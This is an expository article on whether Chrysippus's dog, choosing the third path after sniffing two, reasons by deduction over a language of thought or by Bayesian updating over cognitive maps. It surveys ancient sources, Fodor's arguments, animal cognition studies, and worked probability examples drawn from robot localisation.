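# Can animals infer without a language of thought? Chrysippus's dog, Bayesian cognitive maps and compositionality

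## What did Chrysippus's dog do, and what is in dispute?

Chrysippus's dog is an example from ancient philosophy of an animal that appears to reason. A dog hunting another animal reaches a place where three paths meet. It sniffs two of the paths, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without sniffing it. Ancient authors attribute the example to Chrysippus (c. 280–207 BCE), a head of the Stoic school who, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chrysippus*, developed a propositional logic as an alternative to Aristotle's logic. Propositional logic studies how whole statements combine through words such as "and", "or" and "if".

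The example still interests philosophers because the dog has no language, but its behaviour fits a textbook deduction. The dog may perform that deduction using sentence-like representations in its mind. Michael Rescorla (2009), in *Chrysippus' dog as a case study in non-linguistic cognition*, argues that probabilistic reasoning over mental maps would explain the behaviour equally well.

### The ancient story

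The best-known version of the story comes from Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic of the late second century AD, in his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. He wanted to show that humans have no good grounds for trusting their own sense impressions over those of other animals, and he expected the Stoics to reply that humans have reason and animals do not. So he chose the dog, considered the most worthless of animals, and compared it with the Stoics' own account of what reason does. In his account, the dog seeks what suits it and avoids the whip. It has an art, hunting, and a sort of justice, since it guards its friends and drives off strangers. Sextus adds that, according to Chrysippus, it even has a share in "dialectic", the art of argument.

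English translations of this passage differ in two places, one of which is Chrysippus's attitude to animals. In R. G. Bury's version, reproduced in LibreTexts' *Pyrrhonism*, he "shows special interest in irrational animals". Aberdein's *Logic for Dogs* uses Benson Mates's translation, in which he is "certainly no friend of non-rational animals", and in Mary Mills Patrick's older translation, in *Sextus Empiricus and Greek Scepticism*, he "most attacked" them. The Greek participle joins a prefix meaning "with" to the verb for making war, so, like the English "fight with", it may mean fighting either alongside or against. The hostile reading suits the context better, because Sextus's joke works only if a known opponent of animal reason has inadvertently admitted that a dog can argue.

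The other disagreement is about what the dog does at the crossroads. Where the Greek has *dynamei*, Bury writes that the dog "implicitly reasons", Mates that it "in effect reasons", and Patrick that it reasons "potentially". "Implicitly" suggests a real but unspoken inference, while "in effect" suggests only that the dog behaves as a reasoner would.

More likely than not, Chrysippus never meant to credit dogs with logic, but his own account has not survived, and Sextus was an adversary of the Stoics. Floridi, in *Scepticism, Animal Rationality and the Fortune of Chrysippus' Dog*, thinks that Chrysippus probably made up the scene as a teaching aid. Greeks used "at a place where three roads meet" as an idiom for being in doubt, and a hound was the natural figure for someone who finds the way out. This fits with Chrysippus's reported view that humans have no ethical responsibility towards animals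 because animals are mindless. Aberdein, drawing on the historian Richard Sorabji, suggests that the example was instead meant to show how an animal's natural handling of appearances might pass for reason. Sextus and the later philosopher Porphyry took the example at face value and accused the Stoics of contradicting themselves, but their reading counts for less because they were trying to discredit the Stoics.

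Plutarch, who wrote before Sextus, also tells the story in *De sollertia animalium* (1957 translation), but he ascribes the argument to "logicians" without naming Chrysippus. The speaker in his dialogue calls this testimonial to the dog "false and fraudulent", because the dog perceives the track and has no need of disjunctions. The speaker still thinks animals can reason. He credits dogs with intelligence and reason because of other behaviour, and a few lines earlier he accepts that a fox makes a chain of inferences about the thickness of river ice.

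Early in the first century AD, Philo of Alexandria wrote a dialogue in which a dog follows its quarry's trail to a deep shaft with a track on either side. The dog tests both tracks, then jumps into the shaft. According to Floridi, Philo answered that natural instinct explains this and that the observer supplies the syllogism. He argued that if the dog's search counted as deduction, every human search would too, yet people seldom go through syllogisms when they look for things. This reply counts against conscious deduction, but it doesn't address the idea, central to the modern debate, that a thinker may infer without noticing it.

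The ambiguity persists in the medieval version by Thomas Aquinas, in which the dog takes the remaining path "as if he had used a syllogism". Floridi thinks Aquinas was granting animals the power of choice, while Aberdein counts him among those who deny that the dog uses logic. The words "as if" support Aberdein's reading.

In March 1615, scholars at Cambridge debated before King James I whether dogs could make syllogisms. John Preston argued that a hound holds the disjunction in its mind and gets the next premise by smell. Matthew Wren replied that dogs excel at smelling, not reasoning, but the King sided with Preston. Plutarch had made a point similar to Wren's, and Samuel Taylor Coleridge later made it more precise by suggesting that a breeze could carry the scent from the last path, so the dog wouldn't need to put its nose down. Aberdein observes that this may explain away the anecdote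 but doesn't settle the question behind it. If no scent from the last path reached the dog, something in its mind still led it from finding no scent on two paths to running confidently down the last one without testing it.

### The dog's supposed argument

With the paths labelled A, B and C, the argument that Sextus reports runs as follows:

1. The animal went by path A, or by path B, or by path C.
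2. It did not go by path A.
3. It did not go by path B.
4. Therefore it went by path C.

Logicians call the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B" a disjunctive syllogism. Three options require two inferences of this kind. The first goes from "A or B or C" and "not A" to "B or C", and the second goes from "B or C" and "not B" to "C". This analysis fits Mates's translation, in which the dog makes "repeated applications" of the pattern.

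The argument is valid, meaning that if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true. If the opening statement is true, at least one of its three options is true; the next two premises rule out A and B, so C must be true. The same holds for any three statements, whatever their subject, because the argument's validity comes from its form, that is, from the way "or" and "not" work in it. Chrysippus listed the pattern as the fifth of his "indemonstrables", inferences so basic that they neither need nor allow a proof. Some twentieth-century logicians rejected it as a general rule, objecting that, together with other accepted rules, it allows conclusions that have nothing to do with the premises. Their objection is about how to build a logical system and doesn't make the dog's reasoning look any less sensible.

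The argument is valid, but its premises could still be false. The quarry might have left the paths altogether. Premise 2 also goes beyond what the dog smells, since a dog that finds no scent on a path could have missed a faint or windblown scent on the path the quarry took. The step from "no scent here" to "not this way" is therefore uncertain, and deduction alone does not account for it.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

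Rescorla's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, defines most of the terms that the modern debate needs. A *mental representation* is an item in the mind that has meaning, in that it stands for something or is true or false. If a dog remembers that its bowl is by the door, something in the dog represents the bowl as being there. *Format* is the way a representation is built, as distinct from what it represents. The sentence "The barn is north of the pond" and a sketch with a barn drawn above a pond can convey the same fact in different formats.

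A representation is *compositional* when its meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are arranged. "The barn is north of the pond" and "The pond is north of the barn" contain the same words but differ in meaning because the order differs. Similarly, swapping the two drawings in the sketch would make it represent the pond as north of the barn.

*Logical structure* is the narrower property of being composed with devices such as "not", "or", "if" and "all", as in "The barn is north of the pond or east of it". There is no obvious way to draw this in the sketch. One can draw the barn to the north or to the east, but neither position means "one or the other". More generally, according to the encyclopedia article, neither the negation of a map nor the disjunction of two maps is a map. A representation can therefore be compositional without having logical structure, but not the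 reverse, since joining two statements with "or" is a way of composing them.

A *language of thought* is a system of mental representations built like sentences, with predicates (general terms such as "is a mammal") and logical connectives. In the article's example, a thinker infers the mental sentence *Moby Dick is a mammal* from *whales are mammals* and *Moby Dick is a whale*. The philosopher Jerry Fodor revived this old idea in *The Language of Thought* (1975). Its defenders usually include logical structure in it, but a minimal version requires only that mental representations be compositional. On the minimal version, a mind that worked entirely with maps might count as having a language of thought, and the dispute over the dog would be partly about what the term means. It is clearer to reserve the term for the sentence-like system and discuss compositionality separately.

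A *cognitive map* is a mental representation of an environment's layout, structured by spatial relations. The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats navigate by such maps. A rat with a map of a maze would represent where the food is in relation to the entrance, not just a memorised series of turns.

The last piece of vocabulary is *Bayes's rule*, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some evidence E has come in:

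P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose a hare is equally likely to be in a wood or a field, and a rustle would occur with probability 0.8 if the hare were in the wood and 0.2 if it were in the field. The overall probability of a rustle is then 0.5, so hearing one raises the probability that the hare is in the wood from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8.

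### Three questions about inference and language

People who ask whether the dog can infer "without language" may have any of three questions in mind.

The question may be whether inference needs a public language, such as Greek or English. If it does, dogs cannot infer, because they have no such language. The Stoics distinguished "internal" reason from "external" reason, or speech. Sextus used this distinction against them, remarking that nobody calls a person irrational for being mute.

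They may instead be asking whether inference needs compositional mental representations, or whether it needs logically structured ones. The second requirement is stronger, because logically structured representations must also be compositional. Neither requires a public language, since a creature could think in mental sentences without ever speaking.

In Rescorla's model, the dog shifts probability among maps of where its quarry went, which doesn't require logically structured thought. The model leaves open whether the dog's thoughts are compositional, because maps may well be. William Seager, reviewing Rescorla's chapter and its companions for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds in maps "a kind of compositional structure", though a more restricted kind than language has. Someone who holds only that thoughts have meaningful parts in a meaningful arrangement could accept the whole model.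 They would disagree with it if they also claimed that the parts must include something that works like "or" and "not".

### Three views of animal thought

Rescorla begins the chapter by sorting philosophers by how they relate thought to language. Descartes held that cognition requires language, partly because animals never put words or other signs together to declare their thoughts. In the twentieth century, Donald Davidson defended a version limited to states that are about something, such as belief and desire. Rescorla places Wilfrid Sellars, Robert Brandom and John McDowell in the same camp. These philosophers can admit that talk of what a dog "believes" helps people predict what it will do, but they regard such talk as, strictly speaking, false. On their view, the dog at the crossroads draws no conclusion.

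At the other extreme, some philosophers hold that animal and human thought are alike in kind, even if animals have a narrower range of thoughts. Pierre Gassendi told Descartes that the difference in reasoning seemed "merely one of degree". Rescorla also lists Locke and Hume and, among recent authors, Fodor, Christopher Peacocke and Robert Stalnaker. Hume and Fodor understand the likeness differently. Hume thought that the reasoning from experience on which human life depends is a kind of instinct that we share with beasts. Fodor explains thinking by mental sentences, so if a dog's thought is of the same kind as ours, the dog has such sentences too. A follower of Fodor can therefore take the argument about the three paths as a literal description of what goes on in the dog, while a follower of Hume has no reason to read it that way.

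On an intermediate view, animals think, but in a fundamentally different way from humans. Rescorla attributes this view to Hobbes and Leibniz, and more recently to José Luis Bermúdez, Peter Carruthers, Michael Dummett, Norman Malcolm and Hilary Putnam. Its defenders can accept that some human cognition works like an animal's, provided that humans also have a higher level of cognition that animals lack. Rescorla says their main challenge is to describe a process by which animals think that differs in some principled way from higher human thought. His own account of the dog offers such a process, with maps instead of sentences and changing probabilities instead of deduction. He argues that it explains the dog's behaviour as well as deduction does, which is a weaker claim than that dogs actually think this way.

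## Why think that inference needs a language of thought?

Rey (1998) writes in *Language of thought* that even chimpanzees, which cannot speak, could have a language of thought in their brains. Defenders of the idea think it explains how a brain can reason at all and why thoughts come in related families.

### How a brain could respect validity

Deduction is puzzling if thinking is a physical process. A brain responds to physical properties, such as the strength and timing of electrical signals, and validity is not one of these. Yet people regularly infer true beliefs from other true beliefs, and the dog may do so too. Something must make the physical process produce beliefs that follow logically from earlier ones.

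Jerry Fodor's solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, draws on modern logic and the theory of computing. Logicians can write rules that depend only on the shapes and order of symbols and never lead from true sentences to a false one. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that manipulates symbols by mechanical rules. Such a machine can reason validly without understanding anything, as long as the differences in meaning that matter to the inference correspond to differences in form. Fodor proposed that thinking works this way, with brain states as the symbols.

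Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), give the example of "John went to the store and Mary went to the store". This sentence both contains and implies "Mary went to the store". A machine that detaches the parts of "and" sentences will therefore draw valid inferences, whatever the sentences are about.

The dog needs a different rule. Suppose that A, B and C are mental sentences, each meaning that the quarry took the path of that name, and that the dog also has mental symbols for "or" and "not". Suppose too that its brain performs one operation: whenever it holds a sentence of the form "X or Y" together with "not X", it produces Y. Any sentence, simple or complex, can take the place of X or Y. The hunt then goes as follows:

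1. At the crossroads, the dog forms the sentence "A or (B or C)".
2. It sniffs the first path, finds no scent and forms "not A".
3. The same sentence, A, now stands before "or" and after "not", so the operation produces "B or C".
4. The dog sniffs the second path, finds no scent and forms "not B".
5. The operation applies again, with B as X and C as Y, and produces "C".
6. The belief that C, together with the desire to catch the quarry, sends the dog down the third path.

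Steps 3 and 5 depend only on which symbols match and on their positions, so they would work the same way if A, B and C were about burrows. The dog also does not need a mental sentence that states the rule, because a rule can be implicit in how a system works.

Steps 2 and 4 are not deductions, because the dog could have missed a scent. Fodor and Pylyshyn hoped that formal rules would one day cover uncertain reasoning too, but they admitted in 1988 that nobody yet had a satisfactory logic of evidence. Their account is therefore weakest where the dog goes from not smelling a scent to believing "not A".

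Their opponents were the connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units that excite or inhibit one another. In such a network, a unit that stands for "A and B" might excite another that stands for "A". The network would then get from "A and B" to "A", but the first unit would not contain the second, and the link between them would not get the network from "C and D" to "C". A dog with this kind of brain might have a link from "no scent on the first two paths" to "run down the third" and be unable to exclude options anywhere else, whereas a dog with the operation described above could exclude options of any kind that it could represent.

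People do seem to reason in this general way. Someone who can conclude from "It is cold and wet" that it is cold can do the same with any other "and" sentence they understand, and a single operation on structured symbols explains why. Some philosophers who accept structured symbols think that the meaning of "and" also influences the process, not only its form. That disagreement matters little for the dog's case, since both sides would say it has symbols for "or" and "not". It matters more whether dogs exclude options across many kinds of problem, which an anecdote about one crossroads cannot establish.

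### Productivity and systematicity

Fodor also argued from the *productivity* of thought, which is a finite mind's ability, in principle, to have an unlimited number of different thoughts. For example, people can think about John's daughter, John's daughter's daughter and so on, with no obvious last member of the series. If thoughts consist of reusable parts, and the rules for combining them can apply repeatedly, a finite stock of parts is enough.

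The weakness of the productivity argument is that nobody has more than a finite number of thoughts. Defenders attribute this limit to memory and lifespan, comparing the thinker to someone who knows how to add but runs out of paper. Critics see no reason to credit the mind with an unlimited ability it never displays. Fodor and Pylyshyn found the argument convincing but chose not to rely on it.

They relied instead on *systematicity*, the fact that the ability to have one thought goes with the ability to have certain others. Nobody can think that John loves the girl without also being able to think that the girl loves John. A tourist who had memorised a phrase book could know one of these sentences and not the other, because they would have learned each phrase separately. If a thought has parts that the thinker can rearrange, then anyone who can have one of these thoughts can also have the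 other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that animal minds are systematic too. If they were not, it would be common to find animals that could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but could never learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square. Fodor and Pylyshyn are "prepared to bet" that such animals are rare. They allow for exceptions when a stimulus has special importance, such as the shape of a predator, because an animal may respond to it as an unstructured whole.

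They offered no experiments to support this bet. But even if they were right, systematicity would show only that animal thoughts are compositional. The sketch of the barn and the pond is systematic too, since its two drawings can change places. An animal might be able to rearrange its thoughts in this way without having anything in its mind that means "or".

Gareth Evans made a related demand in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), now known as the *generality constraint*. If a thinker can think that *a* is F, it must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G it has a conception of, and that *b* is F, for every object *b* it can think about. A dog that can think that the hare is running and that the cat is asleep must also be able to think that the hare is asleep and that the cat is running. Evans treated generality as part of having concepts, so he would conclude that an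 animal that could not recombine its ideas had no conceptual thoughts. For Fodor and Pylyshyn, who treated systematicity as a fact about minds that needs explaining, the same animal would be a counterexample to systematicity.

Peter Carruthers, in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)* (2009), argues that Evans's generality constraint is too strong. He sees no reason to deny an animal concepts just because its mind may contain specialised systems that do not share all their information. His weaker version requires only that a creature able to think that *a* is F could also think *some* other things about *a*, and could think of *some* other things that they are F. Carruthers thinks that even bees meet this condition. The weaker constraint makes it easier to credit animals with concepts, but a mind without a language of thought could also meet it more easily.

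### Honeybees and baboons

Honeybees are a good test of these arguments because their navigation is flexible and nobody supposes that they have inner speech. A forager that has found food returns to the hive and dances. The angle of the dance indicates the direction of the food relative to the sun, and the duration of each run indicates its distance. Michael Tetzlaff and Georges Rey's *Systematicity and intentional realism in honeybee navigation* (2009) argues that bees navigate by computing over representations, and that their abilities are systematic in the way a language of thought would explain. A bee can combine different directions with different distances, and is not limited to trips it has memorised.

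The obvious reply is that a map would give the bee the same abilities. Anyone who can mark food north of a hive on a map can also mark it to the south or further away, or swap the food and hive markers. A bee might also store direction and distance as two quantities, which would be less like a map but still not a sentence. The argument works well against the view that bees have only unstructured reactions, but it does less to show which kind of structure they have.

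Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth make a similar argument about baboons in *Baboon Metaphysics*. Female baboons inherit their rank from their mothers, so whole families rank above or below one another, and each family has its own internal order. In one experiment, Cheney, Seyfarth and their colleagues played recordings that imitated a quarrel in which a lower-ranking female threatened a higher-ranking one. Baboons looked towards the loudspeaker for longer when the two callers came from different families than when they came from the same one. A reversal between families would upset the order of the whole group, so the difference suggests that baboons keep track of rank and kinship together. Cheney and Seyfarth conclude that this knowledge is made up of discrete elements, is arranged hierarchically and can take in new members, and they see these features as something like a language of thought.

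In a 2025 article for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Porot and Mandelbaum cite this work as evidence, though controversial, that some animal thought is productive. A baboon can add each new member of the troop to its representation of the hierarchy, with no set limit on the number of additions.

In *A language of baboon thought?* (2009), Elisabeth Camp replies to Cheney and Seyfarth that a diagram could carry the same information. In a family tree with the highest-ranking families at one end, position would show rank, branching would show kinship, and a newborn would be added as a new branch. Such a tree is compositional and can grow without limit, but its branches are suited to one kind of subject, whereas the structure of a sentence can be used for any subject. Evidence that baboons think in sentences would have to show them combining ideas much more freely, across unrelated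 subjects. Camp's reply seems right about rank and kinship, and it applies with more force to the dog's inference, since nothing in the baboon experiment requires a mental "not" or "or".

### Six marks of a language of thought

More recent defenders have largely accepted that structure alone is not enough. In *The Best Game in Town* (2022), Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum agree that maps can be compositional. They make little use of productivity and systematicity, and instead identify a language of thought by six properties. The last column of the table applies each property to the dog, assuming the dog performs a disjunctive syllogism.

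| Property | Meaning | Does the dog's inference need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | One part can go while the rest stays. "Square" can drop out of "pink square object", but in a picture the same patch shows both the colour and the shape. | Yes. "Not" and "or" must be separate from what they apply to. |
| Role-filler independence | A part stays the same in different positions, as "John" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". | Yes. The A in "not A" must be the A in "A or B". |
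| Predicate-argument structure | A general term applies to an object, as in "Mary is tall". | No. |
| Logical operators | The system has symbols such as "not", "and", "or" and "if". | Yes, "not" and "or". |
| Inferential promiscuity | The thinker can use the representations in inference automatically, without a public language. | Yes, at least for this inference. |
| Abstract conceptual content | A symbol can mean "bottle" without giving any particular shape or colour. | Not for the paths, though "not" and "or" are themselves abstract. |

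The third row is the surprising one because predication, more than any other feature, makes a representation like a sentence. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues explain that the step from "A or B" and "not A" to "B" depends only on the logical structure, so A and B could be symbols without parts, or even maps. Whether maps contain predicates is a separate dispute.

In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Porot and Mandelbaum point out that a mind could have logical operators but no predicates, with thoughts of the form "[map 1] or [map 2]". Another mind could have the thought that it is cold and the thought that there are rabbits in the park, yet be unable to join them with "and". A dog with the first kind of mind would perform a genuine disjunctive syllogism without a full language of thought, so showing that the dog deduces would not show that its thoughts are sentence-like throughout.

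They also warn that other representations can function like logical ones. A picture of a park with no rabbits in it conveys much the same information as the sentence "There is no rabbit in the park", but it contains no symbol for "not". Likewise, a dog might represent the first path as empty without having a mental symbol for "not".

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues claim that the six properties tend to occur together, so finding one makes the others more likely. A system could lack some of them and still count as a language of thought. If that is right, good evidence of "not" and "or" in a dog would also be some evidence of predicates. They look for such clusters in human vision, infants, Bayesian models of learning and experiments where animals search for food hidden in cups. The psychologist Susan Carey, in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*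 (2023), grants that some thought without language has some of the properties, but disputes that all six occur together there. Without the clustering, each property would need its own evidence in the dog's case.

Part of the case comes from quick, automatic reasoning in human adults. "Penguins fly" is false, but it follows validly from "All birds fly" and "Penguins are birds". Quilty-Dunn and colleagues report that people are slower to reject a false conclusion like this when it follows from the premises than when it does not. The effect appears even when experimenters ask people to ignore the logic or give them something else to remember at the same time. So logical form seems to affect people who are not trying to reason, which answers Philo's complaint that searchers seldom go through syllogisms. But these people were reading sentences, so the result may not carry over to animals, which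 do not read.

Other experiments suggest that human deduction depends on more than form. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards and must decide which two to turn over to test a rule. Most choose wrongly when the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, but correctly when the rule is that a sealed letter has a 50-lire stamp. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, points out that the subject matter should make no difference to someone reasoning purely by form. Fodor's mechanism may still operate in such cases, but even in humans it would be only part of the explanation.

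### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Some philosophers think that a reasoner must do more than move from suitable premises to a suitable conclusion. In an example Melis adapts from Errol Lord, Sam learns that Barcelona won and concludes that Real Madrid lost. The two teams were playing each other, so Barcelona's win is a good reason for her conclusion. But Sam dislikes Real Madrid so much that she would have drawn the same conclusion from almost anything, so it is an accident that she drew it from a premise that supports it.

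Paul Boghossian proposed in 2014 that a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. This *taking condition* would exclude cases like Sam's. It may also exclude dogs, if taking one thing to support another requires a thought about evidence.

The condition threatens an infinite regress, which Lewis Carroll anticipated in 1895. Suppose that the dog believes "B or C" and "not B". To infer "C", it must also believe that these two premises support "C". But if the inference depends on that belief, the belief is in effect a third premise. The dog must then believe that all three premises support "C", which adds a fourth, and so on, so it never reaches the conclusion.

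Fodor's mechanism avoids the regress because the dog's brain performs the step without needing another sentence to license it. Defenders of the taking condition find this unsatisfying. Melis observes that inferring feels like something we do and that we criticise one another for doing it badly, whereas with a mere mechanism, conclusions would be something that happens to us.

Several philosophers have tried to replace the extra belief with something less demanding, such as an intellectual impression that the conclusion follows. Melis, following Eric Marcus, doubts that this helps, because an impression that the premises support the conclusion is still an attitude to a supposed fact. If the inference needed something else to justify it, the impression does too.

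Melis's own solution has two parts. The first is a test an observer could apply. The reasoner would not draw the conclusion unless the premises reasonably supported it, and would give up the conclusion after losing a premise, unless there were another reason to believe it. Sam fails this test. A dog would pass if it ran down the third path only after finding no scent on the other two, and hesitated if a scent then turned up on one of them.

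The second part concerns what the reasoner experiences. Psychologists have found evidence of "feelings of rightness", a sense that one's thinking is going well or badly, which seems to depend partly on how smoothly it runs. Melis illustrates this with experiments in which humans and other animals judge whether a pattern on a screen is dense or sparse. Correct answers earn a reward, and wrong ones lead to a delay. Once they have learnt the task, they are also allowed to skip a trial without reward or penalty, and they tend to do so when the pattern is hard to classify. A feeling of uncertainty would explain this without any thought such as "I do not know the answer". Melis suggests that a similar feeling accompanies inference, and that the reasoner takes a step only if it feels right.

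Such a feeling has no proposition as its content, so it adds no premise and starts no regress. But it is a poor guide to validity. In studies by Valerie Thompson and colleagues, people's feelings of rightness followed the plausibility of the conclusion more closely than the validity of the argument. Melis replies that feelings need only be reliable in simple cases and can improve with practice. More importantly, the screen experiments test perceptual judgement, and the extension to inference is still a conjecture. The feeling is also much the same whatever the inference, so the dog cannot use it to identify which premises its conclusion rests on. The account must rely on the dispositions in its first part for that.

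If Melis is right, animals can meet the taking condition without thinking about evidence, whatever format they think in. The same kind of feeling can accompany a deduction or a generalisation from experience. A dog that shifted its confidence between maps could therefore take its evidence to support the third path, just as a dog that reasoned in mental sentences could.

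## How could the dog choose the third path by updating maps?

In Rescorla's model, the dog has three cognitive maps of the crossroads, one for each route the quarry may have taken, and it shifts probability among them as it sniffs. The summary of Rescorla's chapter in the collection Lurz (2009) uses the phrase "Bayesian-cum-cartographic model".

### Three maps of one crossroads

The maps all show the same junction and three paths, and differ only in which path the quarry took. It took path A on map A, path B on map B, and path C on map C. No map contains a symbol for "or" or "not".

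The dog has some degree of confidence in each map. Bayesians call this a *credence*, or subjective probability, and it is a fact about the thinker. Rescorla, in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), gives the example of a biased coin with a 0.3 chance of landing heads. Someone who thinks the coin is fair still has a credence of 0.5 in heads. Similarly, a dog might treat three paths as equally likely even if hares nearly always took the left one. The dog's confidence has to rise and fall roughly as the rules of probability require, but the dog doesn't have to do sums.

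As Seager describes the model in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, two failed sniffs are enough to raise the probability of the third map to 1. The model works without Coleridge's breeze or any other evidence the story leaves out.

### How robots use maps and probabilities

Rescorla draws on robotics, where engineers face a problem much like the dog's. A mobile robot has to act on facts it cannot directly detect, such as its own position in a building. Its sensors sometimes give wrong readings, and its wheels slip, so it cannot simply count how far it has travelled. A common solution is to give every possible position a probability and repeat two steps:

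1. **Predict.** When the robot moves, it shifts its probabilities to match the movement and spreads them out a little, because the movement may not have gone as planned. The probability of each new position is the sum, over all the old positions, of the old position's probability times the chance of getting from there to the new one.
2. **Correct.** When a sensor gives a reading, the robot multiplies the probability of each position by the probability of getting that reading there. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes's rule.

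Suppose a robot is in a ring-shaped corridor with four positions. There are doors beside positions 1 and 2 and bare wall beside positions 3 and 4. The robot has a map of the corridor but no information about its starting position. Its sensor tells doors from walls correctly nine times in ten. When the robot tries to move forward one position, it succeeds eight times in ten and otherwise stays put.

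| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After the sensor reports a door | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After trying to move forward | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| After the sensor reports a wall | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

The third row is the prediction step. The robot could be at position 3 because it moved there from position 2 (0.8 × 0.45) or because it was already there and failed to move (0.2 × 0.05). These probabilities add up to 0.37. The last row is a correction. Neither reading identifies the position on its own, but a robot moving from position 2 to position 3 would usually detect a door and then a wall.

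Robots can also build maps as they go. This is harder, because a robot needs to know its position to add what it senses to a map, and it needs a map to work out its position. Engineers deal with this by having the robot assign probabilities to combinations of a map and a position. There are usually too many combinations to list, so programs often keep only a sample of the more likely ones.

The dog's problem is much smaller. It has only three maps to consider, it knows where it is, and the quarry's route doesn't change while the dog sniffs. The prediction step therefore only keeps track of which path the dog is sniffing, and the correction step updates the probability of each map according to whether the dog smells the quarry there.

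The robotics helps Rescorla's argument by offering a process specified in enough detail to run on a machine. It doesn't show that any animal's brain works this way, although researchers had already compared robots with animals. A 1999 paper by Balakrishnan, Bousquet and Honavar, listed in the bibliography in Lurz, is about how rodents work out where they are and what this implies for mobile robots.

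### The effect of two failed sniffs

Suppose the dog starts with a probability of 1/3 for each map. It misses a real scent one time in ten and never smells a scent that isn't there. It sniffs path A and smells nothing.

If map A is accurate, the probability of this result is 0.1, because the dog would have to miss the scent. If map B or map C is accurate, the probability is 1, because there is no scent on path A. Multiplying each map's starting probability by these figures gives 0.033, 0.333 and 0.333. These add up to 0.7, the overall probability of smelling nothing on path A. Dividing each figure by 0.7 gives the probabilities in the second row of the table. The dog then smells nothing on path B, and the same calculation with map B in place of map A gives the third row.

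| | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sniffing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After smelling nothing on path A | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| After smelling nothing on path B | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

Map C ends up ten times as probable as either of the others, although the dog has never sniffed path C, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. When a failed sniff makes one map less probable, the other maps become more probable in proportion to their current probabilities. That is also why map A rises slightly after the second sniff, which was not of path A.

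The result depends on how good the dog's nose is. If the dog misses a real scent with probability *m*, the probability of map C after two failed sniffs is 1 / (1 + 2*m*). This is only 0.5 for a dog that misses half of all scents, and it stays at 1/3 for a dog with no sense of smell. If the dog never misses a scent, *m* is 0, and the probabilities of the three maps are 0, 0.5 and 0.5 after the first sniff and 0, 0 and 1 after the second. Seager's description, in which the third map reaches 1, fits this last case.

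### What if the quarry left the road?

So far the dog has considered only three routes. Suppose it also has a fourth map, on which the quarry ran off into the undergrowth before reaching the paths. The dog gives this map a probability of 0.1 and each of the other three 0.3, and its sense of smell is perfect.

| | Map A | Map B | Map C | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sniffing | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
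| After smelling nothing on path A | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After smelling nothing on path B | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The probability of map C now rises only to 0.75, even if the dog's nose is perfect. The two failed sniffs also make it more likely that the quarry left the road, since that would explain them as well as path C would.

The first premise of the dog's supposed deduction is that the quarry took path A, B or C. The map model replaces this premise with a restriction on the dog's probabilities. The dog reaches certainty about path C only if every map other than the first three has a probability of zero. Bayes's rule multiplies the old probability of a hypothesis, so a map that starts at zero stays there whatever the dog smells. Leaving a map out of the hypothesis space, the set of possibilities that the dog considers, has the same effect.

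Something must therefore explain why the dog considers only these three routes. The map model and the deductive account both face this problem, since a dog that deduces also needs a source for its first premise, that the quarry took one of the three paths. Perhaps in both cases the dog sees three paths and knows from experience that its quarry keeps to them.

The two accounts differ more if the dog sniffs the third path and finds nothing there either. A dog that has deduced "C" and then concludes "not C" has contradicted itself, and the rule for disjunctive syllogism doesn't determine which belief it should give up. Bayes's rule also fails if the dog has a perfect nose and only three maps, because applying the rule would mean dividing by zero. But if the dog allows for missing one scent in ten, the probabilities of the three maps return to 1/3 each. With the fourth, off-road map included,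 they fall to 0.16 each and the probability of the off-road map rises to 0.53, so the dog would have reason to search the undergrowth.

### Why the dog runs without a third sniff

Probabilities alone do not determine what the dog should do. A dog that is 83 per cent sure of path C might still sniff it to be safe. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that the Bayesian framework also includes rules for choosing between actions. These rules combine the probabilities of the outcomes with their *utilities*, numbers that represent how much the agent wants each one. Sniffing is worthwhile if it improves the dog's choice of path enough to make up for the delay.

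Suppose that a sniff takes two seconds and a wrong turn wastes twenty seconds. In the simplest case, the dog has three maps and a perfect sense of smell. The table shows how much time the dog can expect to lose to wrong turns in this case, not counting the time spent sniffing.

| | If it runs now | If it sniffs one more path, then runs | Time saved by the sniff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sniff | 13.3 seconds | 6.7 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
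| After one failed sniff | 10 seconds | 0 seconds | 10 seconds |
| After two failed sniffs | 0 seconds | 0 seconds | 0 seconds |

The first two sniffs save more time than they take. The third would save nothing, so the dog runs.

The third sniff also doesn't help a dog that has three maps and misses one scent in ten, even though this dog still has a one in six chance of being wrong. If it smells something on path C, it will run down path C. If it smells nothing, the probability of each map returns to 1/3, so path C is still as good a choice as any. Neither result gives the dog a reason to choose a different path, so it should skip the sniff unless it is prepared to sniff the paths again when it smells nothing.

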